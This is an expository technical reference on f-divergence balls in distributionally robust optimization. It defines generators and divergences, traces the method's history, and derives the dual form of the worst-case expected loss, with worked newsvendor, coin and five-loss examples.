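# f-Divergence Balls in Distributionally Robust Optimization: Definitions, Examples and the Plug-in Estimator

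## Expected loss, samples and sets of plausible distributions

Distributionally robust optimization is a method for making decisions when the probabilities are uncertain. The decision maker specifies a set of probability distributions that might be correct and chooses the decision with the smallest expected loss under the worst distribution in the set for that decision. Operations researchers use the method for inventory and portfolio problems, and machine learning practitioners use it to train predictive models that must also work for people or places poorly represented in the training data. A common choice of set is an f-divergence ball, which contains every distribution whose f-divergence from a reference distribution is at most a chosen amount. In practice, the reference is usually the empirical distribution of the observed data, and substituting it for the unknown true distribution gives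 the plug-in estimator.

### Loss and expected loss

A loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome is for a given decision. A negative loss is a gain. The standard example in operations research is the newsvendor, who must order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. Suppose a copy costs 1, sells for 3 and is worthless the next day. A vendor who orders 10 copies pays 10. If 6 copies sell, they bring in 18, so the loss is −8. If only 2 sell, they bring in 6, so the loss is 4. The usual notation is ℓ(θ; X), where θ is the decision and X is the random outcome. In machine learning, θ is the set of adjustable numbers in a model, X is a data point, and ℓ measures the model's error on it.

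A probability distribution P assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the expected loss E_P[ℓ(θ; X)] is the average of the losses weighted by those probabilities. If demand were 2 with probability 1/4 and 6 with probability 3/4, an order of 10 copies would have an expected loss of 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (−8) = −5. A vendor who knows the distribution of demand can solve the problem exactly. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (Das, Dhara and Natarajan, 2018) gives the best order as the smallest quantity that covers demand with probability at least 1 − c/p, where c is the unit cost and p the price. This probability, called the critical ratio, is 2/3 here.

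Real vendors do not know the true distribution, P0, but they have n past observations. The empirical distribution P̂n gives each observation the weight 1/n, so the expected loss under P̂n is the average loss over the sample. Choosing the decision with the lowest average loss is called empirical risk minimization in machine learning and sample average approximation in operations research.

The running example is a sample of five losses, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which one decision incurred on five occasions. Their mean is 2. The squared deviations from the mean are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, so the variance (dividing by n) is 10/5 = 2.

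### Why the sample average can mislead

Five observations give little information about a distribution. If the five losses are independent draws from a distribution whose variance is also 2, their average has a standard deviation of √(2/5), about 0.63, so a true expected loss of 2.6 would not be surprising. This error shrinks slowly as the sample size n grows, in proportion to 1/√n.

Optimization makes the error worse. Suppose two decisions both have a true expected loss of 2, and the sample average of each is off by 0.5, independently and with equal chance of being too high or too low. The lower of the two averages is 1.5 three times out of four and 2.5 otherwise, so its mean is 1.75. Each average is unbiased, but the lower one underestimates the true loss on average, because a decision is more likely to be chosen when its sample average is too low. Several fields discovered this separately.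 Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list its names, including the optimizer's curse, optimization bias and, in machine learning, overfitting.

The other difficulty is that future outcomes may come from a different distribution than past ones, and more data does not solve this. *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (2024) illustrates that when demand drifts, even a confidence interval for its mean or variance can go out of date. Namkoong and Deng (2023), in *Lecture 5* of the course Reliable Statistical Learning, compare the demographic make-up of low-income adults in Oregon and Texas. A model that closely fits Oregon's population may fit Texas's badly, and a million more records from Oregon would not help. The shift can also be subtle. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally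 Robust Optimization*, cite studies in which models did worse on a new test set, even though researchers had built it by the same procedure as the old one.

### The worst case over a set

Let 𝒬 be a set of distributions that the decision maker regards as plausible. The worst-case expected loss of a decision θ over this set is

sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ; X)] : Q in 𝒬 },

the largest expected loss that any distribution in the set produces (sup, for supremum, also covers sets in which no single distribution quite attains the largest value). Min-max choice means taking the θ that makes this number smallest. The appeal of the rule is a guarantee that follows at once from the definition. If the distribution that generates future outcomes lies in 𝒬, the expected loss of the chosen decision cannot exceed the worst-case value, and no other decision comes with a lower bound of this kind. If the distribution lies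 outside 𝒬, the guarantee lapses. *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* reserves the word misspecification for that case.

The worst-case expected loss depends on the choice of 𝒬. *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) places distributionally robust optimization between two older methods. When 𝒬 holds a single distribution, the problem is ordinary stochastic optimization, which minimizes expected loss and takes its probabilities as known. When 𝒬 holds every distribution on the possible outcomes, the worst distribution puts all its weight on the worst outcome, and the problem becomes classical robust optimization, which doesn't use probabilities. For the five-loss sample, these extremes give 2 and 4, and a set of intermediate size gives a value in between.

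Besides the min-max rule, Rahimian and Mehrotra describe the optimistic rule, which minimizes the expected loss under the best distribution in the set, and the Hurwicz criterion, a weighted mix of the optimistic and min-max rules. Both alternatives typically lead to non-convex problems, which are much harder to solve, so the min-max rule is usually more convenient as well as more cautious.

### Reweighting the sample

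The simplest way to build alternatives to a distribution P is to keep its outcomes and change their weights. If Q is the new distribution, the likelihood ratio L = dQ/dP is the factor by which Q multiplies the weight of each outcome. It cannot be negative, and its average under P must be exactly 1, since otherwise the new weights would not add up to 1. Any function with these two properties defines a distribution Q, and the expected loss under Q is an average under P of the reweighted losses:

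E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[L·ℓ].

Many changes in a population take this form. If one fifth of a dataset comes from cities and the future population will be two fifths urban but otherwise the same, then L = 2 for every urban record and 0.75 for every rural one. The average of L over the dataset is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.

For the five losses, each starting weight is 0.2. Consider new weights that grow in step with the loss:

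| Loss | Weight under P̂n | Likelihood ratio | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |

The ratios average 1, as they must, and the expected loss rises from 2 to 0 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 1.6 = 3. The increase of 1 is the covariance between the likelihood ratio and the loss under P̂n. The change in expected loss always equals this covariance, so a reweighting raises the expected loss when higher losses tend to get more weight. The same five weights in reverse order would lower the expected loss to 1.

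Now suppose a second decision has a constant loss of 2.4, and let 𝒬 contain only P̂n and the new distribution in the table. The original decision has the lower sample average loss, 2 against 2.4, but its worst-case expected loss over 𝒬 is 3, so the min-max rule selects the second decision. If future outcomes do follow P̂n, the second decision's expected loss is 0.4 higher than the original's.

Reweighting cannot give weight to an outcome that has probability zero under P, so no reweighting of the five losses produces an expected loss above 4, even if a loss of 10 is possible but absent from the sample. Other constructions, such as Wasserstein balls, allow distributions with new outcomes, but Duchi and Namkoong note that the resulting problems remain hard to solve.

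### Where worst-case sets came from

Rahimian and Mehrotra call the economist Herbert Scarf "arguably the first" to optimize against a set of distributions. In 1958 Scarf studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of demand, and who prepares for the worst of all the demand distributions that share them. The worst case for any given order turns out to have just two possible values of demand, and the best order has a short formula. With η for the critical ratio, it is

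q* = μ + (σ/2) · (2η − 1) / √(η(1 − η)),

as long as η exceeds σ²/(μ² + σ²). Below that threshold the vendor should order nothing.

Scarf compared this rule with the best order for a known demand distribution, the normal approximation to a Poisson distribution. With a mean and variance of 50 and a critical ratio of 0.9, the formula gives an order of 59.4, against 59.1 for the normal distribution. At a critical ratio of 0.99 the orders differ much more, at about 85 and 66. For the order of 59.4, the two-point worst case is a demand of 47.6 with probability 0.9 and of 71.2 with probability 0.1, which is an implausible pattern of demand. Critics have taken this as a sign that the method guards against unrealistic scenarios. Das and colleagues reply that the order quantity is what matters in practice, and that Scarf's order is also the best one for a single, smooth-tailed demand distribution,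 a censored Student's t distribution with infinite variance. Their argument supports the rule where very high demand is a real possibility. It is weaker for a vendor whose demand is well behaved, who would be left with many unsold papers.

Economists came to the same rule by studying preferences. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986 working paper, published in a journal in 1989) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100. People tend to be indifferent between the colours within each urn but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability explains this, because black and red would both have to be less likely than 1/2 in urn B. A set of probabilities can explain it.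 If the chance of black in urn B could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the worst-case expected winnings are $30 for either colour, against $50 for urn A.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a short list of conditions on preferences holds exactly when a person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions. The distinctive condition is uncertainty aversion, which means that someone indifferent between two options never prefers either of them to a mixture of the two. The theorem is a strong argument that min-max choice can be coherent. It doesn't determine which set to use, because the set, like utility, is part of the description of the person's tastes.

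The macroeconomists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent gave a way to construct the set. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) draws on robust control, the branch of engineering that designs systems to keep working when the model behind them is wrong. The decision maker starts with one approximating model and considers a set of others that would be hard to tell apart from it on limited data. A fictitious opponent then picks the worst model in the set. Relative entropy limits how far the alternatives can be from the approximating model. It is another name for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio between the alternative and the approximating model. Hansen and colleagues show that the result fits Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, with a set specified by only a central model and one number. This set is an f-divergence ball,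 of a kind that Ian Petersen and co-workers had already used in control theory.

Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2013), in *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities*, brought the whole family of f-divergences into robust optimization. When there are finitely many outcomes, the expected loss is a sum of probabilities times losses, and the probabilities can be treated as the uncertain parameters that robust optimization could already handle. Ben-Tal and colleagues wanted a set of distributions to agree with the data, have a statistical meaning and lead to a problem that a computer can solve efficiently. Scarf's kind of set agrees poorly with the data because, as Kuhn and colleagues observe, very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, and implausible ones stay in the set however much data comes in. A ball around the observed frequencies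 can shrink as data accumulates. Giuseppe Calafiore had already used Kullback-Leibler sets for portfolios, and Diego Klabjan and co-workers had used chi-squared sets for inventories. Ben-Tal and colleagues treated these as instances of one construction, interpreted the balls as approximate confidence sets for the unknown probabilities, and showed that the worst-case problem remains tractable for most of the usual divergences.

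When the ball is meant to cover sampling error, its radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size. Duchi and Namkoong instead keep the radius fixed, because a difference between past and future populations does not shrink as the sample grows.

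## What an f-divergence measures

An f-divergence measures how far a distribution Q is from the nominal distribution P by reducing the likelihood ratio L = dQ/dP to one number. The radius of a ball limits this number. If Q equals P, every outcome has a ratio of 1 and the divergence is 0. The divergence grows as the ratios spread out around 1, and the generator f determines how much each ratio adds.

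### Definition and basic properties

The f-divergence of Q from P is the average of f(L) under P:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(L)].

With finitely many outcomes, the f-divergence of Q from P is the sum of p·f(q/p) over the outcomes, where p and q are the probabilities of an outcome under P and Q.

The generator f must be convex, with f(1) = 0 and f(t) = +∞ for negative t. The condition f(1) = 0 gives every distribution a divergence of zero from itself, and the infinite value below zero rules out negative weights. Convexity means that a straight line between two points on the graph of f never runs below the graph. As a result, any mixture of two distributions within ρ of P is also within ρ of P, so the ball is a convex set of the kind that Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem describes. Kuhn and colleagues also require lower semicontinuity, which prevents f from jumping upwards at the edge of its domain.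 If f did jump at t = 0, a ball could contain distributions that give some outcome less and less weight but not the one that gives it none, and there might then be no distribution that attains the worst case.

Convexity also ensures that the divergence is never negative. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The average of L under P is 1, so

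E_P[f(L)] ≥ f(E_P[L]) = f(1) = 0.

For the divergence to be zero only when Q = P, f must be strictly convex at 1, a condition that *Csiszár indices and interpolating copulas* (2026) lists for this purpose. It means that the graph of f is not a straight line on any open interval containing 1. The total variation generator ½|t − 1| satisfies the condition because its two straight pieces meet in a corner at 1. A generator that equals 0 from t = 0 to t = 2 and is infinite beyond fails it. Under this generator, the earlier reweighting of the five losses has zero divergence because none of its ratios was above 2, although it raised the expected loss.

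Two different generators can define the same divergence. Adding c(t − 1) to f, for any constant c, gives

E_P[f(L) + c(L − 1)] = D_f(Q‖P) + c(E_P[L] − 1) = D_f(Q‖P).

Adding c(t − 1) to a generator doesn't change the divergence, which is why some papers define the Kullback-Leibler divergence with t log t and others with t log t − t + 1. The longer formula is often more convenient because it is zero at t = 1 and positive everywhere else, so each outcome contributes at least zero. By contrast, t log t is negative between 0 and 1. For any generator that is differentiable at 1, a suitable choice of c makes it flat at 1 and nonnegative everywhere.

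The general definition goes back to Alfréd Rényi's *On Measures of Entropy and Information* (1961). Imre Csiszár and Tetsuzo Morimoto each published it in 1963, and S. M. Ali and S. D. Silvey in 1966. *On Data-Processing and Majorization Inequalities for f-Divergences with Applications* (2019) credits Csiszár, Morimoto, and Ali and Silvey with introducing the class independently. The class includes quantities that already existed in separate fields, such as the chi-squared statistic from goodness-of-fit tests, the total variation distance from functional analysis and relative entropy from information theory.

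### Generators and their scales

| Divergence | Generator f(t) for t ≥ 0 | Order k in the Cressie-Read family |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | ½(t − 1)² | 2 |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | t log t − t + 1 | 1, as a limit |
| Squared Hellinger | 2(√t − 1)² | ½ |
| Reverse KL | −log t + t − 1 | 0, as a limit |
| Total variation | ½∣t − 1∣ | not a member |
| Cressie-Read | (t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)) | any k except 0 and 1 |

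The Cressie-Read family links most of the others. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) traces it to a 1984 paper by Cressie and Read. The generator's second derivative is t^(k−2), so a higher order k makes the generator steeper for ratios t far above 1, and a lower order makes it steeper for ratios near 0.

The smooth generators in the table all have a second derivative of 1 at t = 1, but not all papers use this scale. For chi-squared, Kuhn and colleagues use (t − 1)², twice the generator above, while Duchi and Namkoong include the factor ½. The squared Hellinger distance has several versions. According to *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015), the usual one corresponds to ½(√t − 1)², a quarter of the generator in the table.

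If a paper's generator is a times the one here, its divergences are a times as large, so a radius of ρ here corresponds to aρ there. For smooth generators, a is the second derivative of the paper's generator at 1, and terms of the form c(t − 1) do not affect it. A chi-squared radius of 0.2 in Kuhn and colleagues' convention is therefore 0.1 here. Rényi used base-2 logarithms, which give the KL divergence in bits. This reference uses natural logarithms, so dividing its KL divergences by log 2, about 0.693, converts them to bits.

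Reverse KL is also called the likelihood divergence, Burg entropy or the empirical likelihood divergence. "Chi-squared" normally means the Pearson version in the table, but some papers use the Neyman version, which swaps the roles of the two distributions and has order k = −1. Papers on information theory often write D_f(P‖Q) with Q as the reference distribution, so their formulas match the ones here only after swapping P and Q.

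### A biased coin

Let P be a fair coin, with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) for heads and tails, and let Q be a biased coin with probabilities (0.8, 0.2). The likelihood ratio of Q to P is 1.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails. Both ratios are 0.6 away from 1, so the chi-squared divergence is ½ × 0.36 = 0.18 and the total variation is ½ × 0.6 = 0.30. The KL generator is 0.152 at 1.6 and 0.233 at 0.4, so the KL divergence is their average, 0.193.

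Swapping the coins makes the biased one the reference. The ratios become 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for heads and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for tails, and most of the divergences change:

| Divergence | Biased coin from fair coin, D_f(Q‖P) | Fair coin from biased coin, D_f(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.180 | 0.281 |
| KL | 0.193 | 0.223 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Reverse KL | 0.223 | 0.193 |
| Total variation | 0.300 | 0.300 |

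An f-divergence can change when its two distributions are swapped, so it is not in general a distance in the ordinary sense. Kuhn and colleagues explain that swapping the distributions has the same effect as replacing f(t) with t·f(1/t). This turns KL into reverse KL and a Cressie-Read divergence of order k into one of order 1 − k, but leaves squared Hellinger and total variation unchanged. In distributionally robust optimization, the nominal distribution normally stays in the second position, and one chooses between KL and reverse KL instead of choosing a direction.

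The rows of the table are in different units, so a total variation of 0.30 can't be compared directly with a KL divergence of 0.193. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, which here is heads, with probability 0.5 under P and 0.8 under Q. KL is an average log-likelihood ratio, so over 100 tosses of the biased coin the log-likelihood ratio of Q to P averages 19.3. Kuhn and colleagues show that chi-squared, in their scaling, is the largest value, over all functions of the outcome, of the squared change in the function's mean divided by its variance under P. For one toss, the mean share of heads changes by 0.3 and the variance under the fair coin is 0.25, which gives 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, or 0.18 after halving.

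Inequalities connect the different units. The best known is Pinsker's, which states that

KL ≥ 2 × (total variation)².

For the coins, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, just below the KL divergence of 0.193. Because total variation is symmetric, the bound also holds for reverse KL, which is 0.223. KL divergence has no general upper bound in terms of total variation. Suppose the reference coin always lands heads and the other lands tails with probability 0.01. The total variation is only 0.01, but the KL divergence is infinite, because the second coin can produce a result that the reference coin cannot.

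### Processing the data cannot increase the divergence

By the data-processing inequality, applying the same procedure to data from P and from Q cannot increase the f-divergence between the two distributions. The procedure might record only part of each outcome, round it, or add random noise to it.

Merging several outcomes into one cannot increase an f-divergence. The likelihood ratio of the merged outcome is an average of the original ratios, weighted by their probabilities under P. By Jensen's inequality, f of this average is at most the average of f over the original ratios, with the same weights.

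The reweighted five-loss sample has a chi-squared divergence of 0.25 from the empirical distribution. Suppose we record only whether the loss was at least 3. This event has probability 0.4 under the empirical distribution and 0.7 under the reweighted one, and the chi-squared divergence falls to 0.1875. The total variation remains 0.30, because this record still separates the outcomes whose weight rose from the rest. If we instead record only how far each loss was from 2, losses of 0 and 4 merge, as do losses of 1 and 3. Both distributions then give distances of 2, 1 and 0 the probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so every f-divergence between them is zero.

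In a machine learning problem, the loss is computed from a data point. So if the distribution of customers or patients shifts by a divergence of at most ρ, the distribution of the model's losses also shifts by at most ρ.

### Curvature at 1

When Q is close to P, all the ratios are close to 1, and only the shape of f near 1 matters. Write a ratio as 1 + u. For a smooth generator with f(1) = 0 and f′(1) = 0, the Taylor expansion is

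f(1 + u) ≈ ½ f″(1) u².

Averaging over P gives D_f(Q‖P) ≈ ½ f″(1) E_P[(L − 1)²]. With f″(1) = 1, the right-hand side is the chi-squared divergence, so every smooth divergence in the table is nearly the same when L is close to 1.

A coin that lands heads with probability 0.55 has a chi-squared divergence of 0.00500 from a fair coin, a KL divergence of 0.00501 and a reverse KL divergence of 0.00503. If the heads probability is 0.8, the three divergences range from 0.18 to 0.22. The choice among smooth generators therefore makes little difference for a small radius and more for a large one, as long as the paper's divergence has been converted to a common scale.

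Total variation behaves differently because ½|t − 1| has a corner at 1 and no second derivative there. Reducing the coin's bias from 0.3 to 0.05 divides the total variation by 6 but the chi-squared divergence by 36.

### Growth at infinity

The behaviour of f for large t determines how much the divergence rises when Q concentrates on rare outcomes. Suppose Q gives probability q to an outcome that has a much smaller probability p under P. With t = q/p, the outcome contributes

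p·f(q/p) = q · f(t)/t.

The quantity f(t)/t is therefore the divergence per unit of probability placed on an outcome whose ratio is t. It never decreases as t rises above 1. Li (2026) gives a short proof in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with ϕ-divergences*. If 1 < t < y, then t = αy + (1 − α) for some α between 0 and 1. Convexity and f(1) = 0 give f(t) ≤ α·f(y). Since αy ≤ t, dividing by t gives f(t)/t ≤ f(y)/y.

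So f(t)/t either grows without limit or approaches a finite limit. Li calls the growth of f superlinear in the first case and sublinear in the second. The following table shows how much an outcome with probability 0.1 under Q contributes to the divergence as its probability p under P decreases.

| Divergence | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.000001 | Limit as p falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.405 | 4.90 | about 5,000 | ∞ |
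| KL | 0.140 | 0.362 | 1.05 | ∞ |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.094 | 0.162 | 0.199 | 0.2 |
| Reverse KL | 0.067 | 0.094 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| Total variation | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.05 |

Chi-squared and KL both grow superlinearly, but chi-squared grows much faster. When an outcome of nominal probability p is raised to a fixed larger probability, its contribution is roughly proportional to 1/p under chi-squared but rises only with the logarithm of 1/p under KL. A KL divergence of a little over 1 is enough to turn a one-in-a-million outcome into a one-in-ten outcome. Cressie-Read divergences grow superlinearly when k is greater than 1 and sublinearly when k is less than 1, in which case f(t)/t tends to 1/(1 − k). Li's superlinear examples also include the generator behind conditional value at risk, which is infinite beyond a fixed ratio, and the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of KL and reverse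 KL. The sublinear ones include total variation, Hellinger, reverse KL and Neyman's chi-squared. With sublinear growth, an outcome too rare to show up in a sample can still have substantial probability in the worst case, and Li proves that no fixed sample size is then enough for every nominal distribution.

Similarly, if Q gives no weight to an outcome of probability p, that outcome adds p·f(0) to the divergence. The value f(0) is 1 for KL, ½ for chi-squared and infinite for reverse KL. The reweighting of the five losses gave no weight to the loss of 0. Its divergence from the empirical distribution is 0.33 for KL, 0.25 for chi-squared and infinite for reverse KL. A reverse KL ball around a sample therefore contains only distributions that keep some weight on every observation.

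### Outcomes that P excludes

The definition E_P[f(L)] needs a likelihood ratio, which doesn't exist for an outcome that has positive probability under Q and none under P. The last column of the table suggests how to extend it. Let f′(∞) stand for the limit of f(t)/t, and let m be the total probability that Q gives to outcomes excluded by P. The generalized definition is

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(L)] + f′(∞)·m,

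where L now covers only the outcomes that P allows, so its average is 1 − m. If m = 0, the second term is zero, even when f′(∞) is infinite.

If f grows superlinearly, any m above zero makes the divergence infinite, so the extension adds no distributions to a KL or chi-squared ball. If f grows at most linearly, the extension can add distributions with much larger expected losses. For example, suppose Q moves a tenth of the weight of each of the five losses to a new loss of 10. Each ratio is then 0.9 and m = 0.1. The total variation is 0.05 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.10, the reverse KL divergence is 0.105, and the expected loss rises from 2 to 2.8. If the new loss were 1,000 instead, both divergences would be the same, but the expected loss would be 101.8.

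Kuhn and colleagues distinguish the ball under the generalized definition from the restricted ball, which Ben-Tal and colleagues used and which contains only distributions with m = 0. Most of the literature on distributionally robust optimization uses restricted balls, which don't require a list of outcomes that might occur but haven't.

### Other ways to compare distributions

Several other measures are also called divergences or distances, and some of them are close relatives. The Rényi divergence of order α is

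D_α(Q‖P) = log E_P[L^α] / (α − 1).

The logarithm is outside the average, so this is not an f-divergence. It is, however, an increasing function of the Cressie-Read divergence of the same order, for any positive α other than 1:

D_α = log(1 + α(α − 1)·D_f) / (α − 1).

For the coins and α = 2, E_P[L²] is 1.36 and the Rényi divergence is log 1.36 = 0.307. The chi-squared divergence of 0.18 gives the same second moment, since 1 + 2 × 0.18 = 1.36. Bounding one divergence therefore bounds the other, with a converted radius, and Duchi and Namkoong use the Cressie-Read form because it is easier to analyse. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) writes the same constraint as a bound on a moment, since for k > 1 a Cressie-Read divergence is at most ρ exactly when E_P[L^k] is at most 1 + k(k − 1)ρ.

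The logarithm makes the Rényi divergence additive. With two independent tosses of each coin, it doubles to 0.615, while the chi-squared divergence rises from 0.18 to 0.425. Rényi derived these measures from a short list of postulates, including additivity, and proved that only KL and the divergences of order α satisfy them.

A Bregman divergence is the gap, at one point, between a convex function and its tangent at another point. The squared Euclidean distance between two lists of probabilities is an example. The KL divergence is both a Bregman divergence and an f-divergence, but not all Bregman divergences satisfy the data-processing inequality. Suppose four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25 each, and these change to 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. The squared distance is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. Merging the first two outcomes and the last two discards information, but it doubles the squared distance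 to 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. The chi-squared divergence between the two distributions does not change.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike an f-divergence, it depends on how far apart the outcomes are. In the five-loss sample, moving a weight of 0.1 from the loss of 2 to the loss of 3 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, and moving it to the loss of 4 gives 0.2. Both changes give the same KL, chi-squared and total variation divergences, because they produce the same probability ratios at different losses.

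## The ball and its worst-case distribution

The f-divergence ball of radius ρ around a nominal distribution P contains every distribution Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. The usual, restricted version also requires Q to put weight only where P does. The worst-case expected loss of a decision is the largest expected loss over the ball:

R_f(P) = sup { E_Q[ℓ] : D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ }.

### The centre, the radius and the order of the arguments

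Any distribution can be the centre P of the ball. In theoretical work, P is often the true distribution P0. In practice, it may be the empirical distribution or a model, such as a normal distribution fitted to past demand. Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, also allow scenarios from simulations or experts.

The radius ρ sets how far Q may be from P. At ρ = 0 the ball contains only P (if f is strictly convex at 1), so the worst case is the ordinary expected loss. A larger ball contains every smaller one with the same centre, so the worst case never falls as ρ grows. It is also concave in ρ, because an even mixture of a distribution within ρ₁ and another within ρ₂ lies within (ρ₁ + ρ₂)/2 and has the average of their expected losses. For the five losses 0 to 4, a chi-squared radius of 0.25 raises the worst case from 2 to 3. The worst case reaches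 4 only at a radius of 2, when the ball first includes the distribution with all its weight on the largest loss. A KL ball includes that distribution from a radius of log 5, about 1.61, and a reverse KL ball never includes it.

If some distribution Q has a finite divergence D from P but an infinite expected loss, then reducing the radius of the ball cannot make the worst-case expected loss finite. By convexity, the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ has a divergence of at most εD from P, and its expected loss is still infinite. Every ball with a positive radius contains such a mixture for small enough ε. In *What's in a ball?*, Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) similarly prove that, for a broad class of divergences, small balls contain as wide a range of tail behaviour as large ones. They also stress that balls from different divergences are not equivalent, since a model at a finite distance under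 one divergence can be infinitely far away under another.

The order of the arguments also matters. A KL ball of radius 0.2 around the fair coin contains the biased coin from the earlier table, but a reverse KL ball of the same radius does not. The likelihood of the data under Q, which is the product of the probabilities that Q gives to the observations, equals e^(−nD) times the likelihood under P̂n, where D is the reverse KL divergence. With five observations and a radius of 0.1, the reverse KL ball around P̂n therefore contains the distributions under which the data are at least e^(−0.5), or about 61%, as likely as under P̂n. Kuhn and colleagues trace the name "likelihood divergence" to this property.

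A ball's name does not reliably indicate the order of the distributions in the divergence. *Optimistic Distributionally Robust Optimization for Nonparametric Likelihood Approximation* (Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2019) uses "KL ball" for what this report calls a reverse KL ball, and Love and Bayraksan found the same naming in several other papers.

### A linear objective over likelihood ratios

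In terms of the likelihood ratio L = dQ/dP, finding the worst case means choosing L to

maximize E_P[L·ℓ] subject to L ≥ 0, E_P[L] = 1 and E_P[f(L)] ≤ ρ.

The objective and the condition that the weights add up to 1 are both linear in L. The ball is convex, so any local maximum over it is global. With n observations, the unknowns are n ratios, and standard software can solve the problem directly.

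If the loss is convex in θ, so is the worst-case expected loss. For each fixed ratio L, E_P[L·ℓ(θ; X)] is convex in θ because L is nonnegative, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. But minimizing the worst-case expected loss directly requires solving a maximization problem at every θ tried. A dual form avoids this by replacing the inner maximum with a minimum over two numbers.

### Deriving the dual form

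The derivation puts prices on the constraints. Let λ ≥ 0 be the price of a unit of divergence and η, which can have either sign, the price of a unit of probability. The Lagrangian adds to the objective the value of whatever each constraint leaves unused:

E_P[L·ℓ] + λ(ρ − E_P[f(L)]) + η(1 − E_P[L]).

For any L that satisfies the constraints, the second term is at least zero and the third is exactly zero. The Lagrangian is then at least E_P[L·ℓ]. Its maximum over all L ≥ 0, with the other two constraints removed, is therefore an upper bound on R_f(P), whatever the values of λ and η. Collecting the terms that contain L gives

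E_P[L(ℓ − η) − λ f(L)] + λρ + η.

Nothing now links the ratio of one outcome to the ratio of another, so the maximization can take place separately for each outcome. For an outcome with loss ℓ, the task is to choose a number t ≥ 0 that maximizes t(ℓ − η) − λf(t). The convex conjugate of f gives the answer. Its definition is

f*(s) = sup over t of { st − f(t) },

the largest gap between the straight line st and the generator. Taking λ outside shows that the maximum for the outcome is λ f*((ℓ − η)/λ). The upper bound is then the average of these maxima plus λρ + η, and the best bound comes from minimizing over both prices:

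R_f(P) = inf over λ ≥ 0 and η of { E_P[λ f*((ℓ − η)/λ)] + λρ + η }.

The argument so far proves only that the left side is at most the right side. Namkoong (2020), in *Lecture 4*, obtains equality from the constant ratio L = 1, which has zero divergence and so satisfies the divergence constraint strictly whenever ρ > 0. In a convex problem, such a point (a Slater point) normally makes the two sides equal. Kuhn and colleagues show that equality holds if ρ is positive, f is continuous at 1, and the expected loss under P is not −∞. All the generators in the earlier table are continuous at 1. Ben-Tal and colleagues had proved the equality for nominal distributions with finitely many outcomes, and Shapiro (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Programming*, extended it to general ones.

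The conjugates of the main generators are:

| Divergence | f*(s) | Range of s where f* is finite |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | s + ½s² for s ≥ −1; −½ for s < −1 | all s |
| KL | e^s − 1 | all s |
| Squared Hellinger | 2s/(2 − s) | s < 2 |
| Reverse KL | −log(1 − s) | s < 1 |
| Total variation | max(s, −½) | s ≤ ½ |

If the range has an upper end, that end is f′(∞), the limit of f(t)/t as t → ∞. If s is larger than this limit, st rises faster than f(t), and st − f(t) grows without bound.

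Suppose the chi-squared radius is 0.25 for the five losses. With λ = 1 and η = 2, the values of (ℓ − 2)/1 are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Their conjugates are −0.5, −0.5, 0, 1.5 and 4, which average 0.9, so the bound is 0.9 + 0.25 + 2 = 3.15. With η still at 2, the bound is 3.25 for λ = 4 and 3 for λ = 2. The bound at λ = 2 shows that no distribution in the ball has an expected loss above 3. The reweighting in the earlier table has an expected loss of 3 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.25, so it lies in the ball and is the worst case. The pair λ = 2 and η = 2 is a certificate of the upper bound, which can be checked without searching the ball.

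If the loss is convex in θ, the expression inside the infimum is jointly convex in θ, λ and η. We can then choose the decision by a single minimization over all three variables. When the average is taken over a sample, it is a finite sum.

### The worst-case likelihood ratio

The worst-case ratio for an outcome is the t that attains the maximum in the conjugate. Where f* is differentiable and λ > 0, this is

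L = f*′((ℓ − η)/λ).

For the chi-squared divergence, the formula gives L = 1 + (ℓ − η)/λ, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2 and η = 2, it becomes L = ℓ/2, which matches the ratios in the earlier table of reweighted losses.

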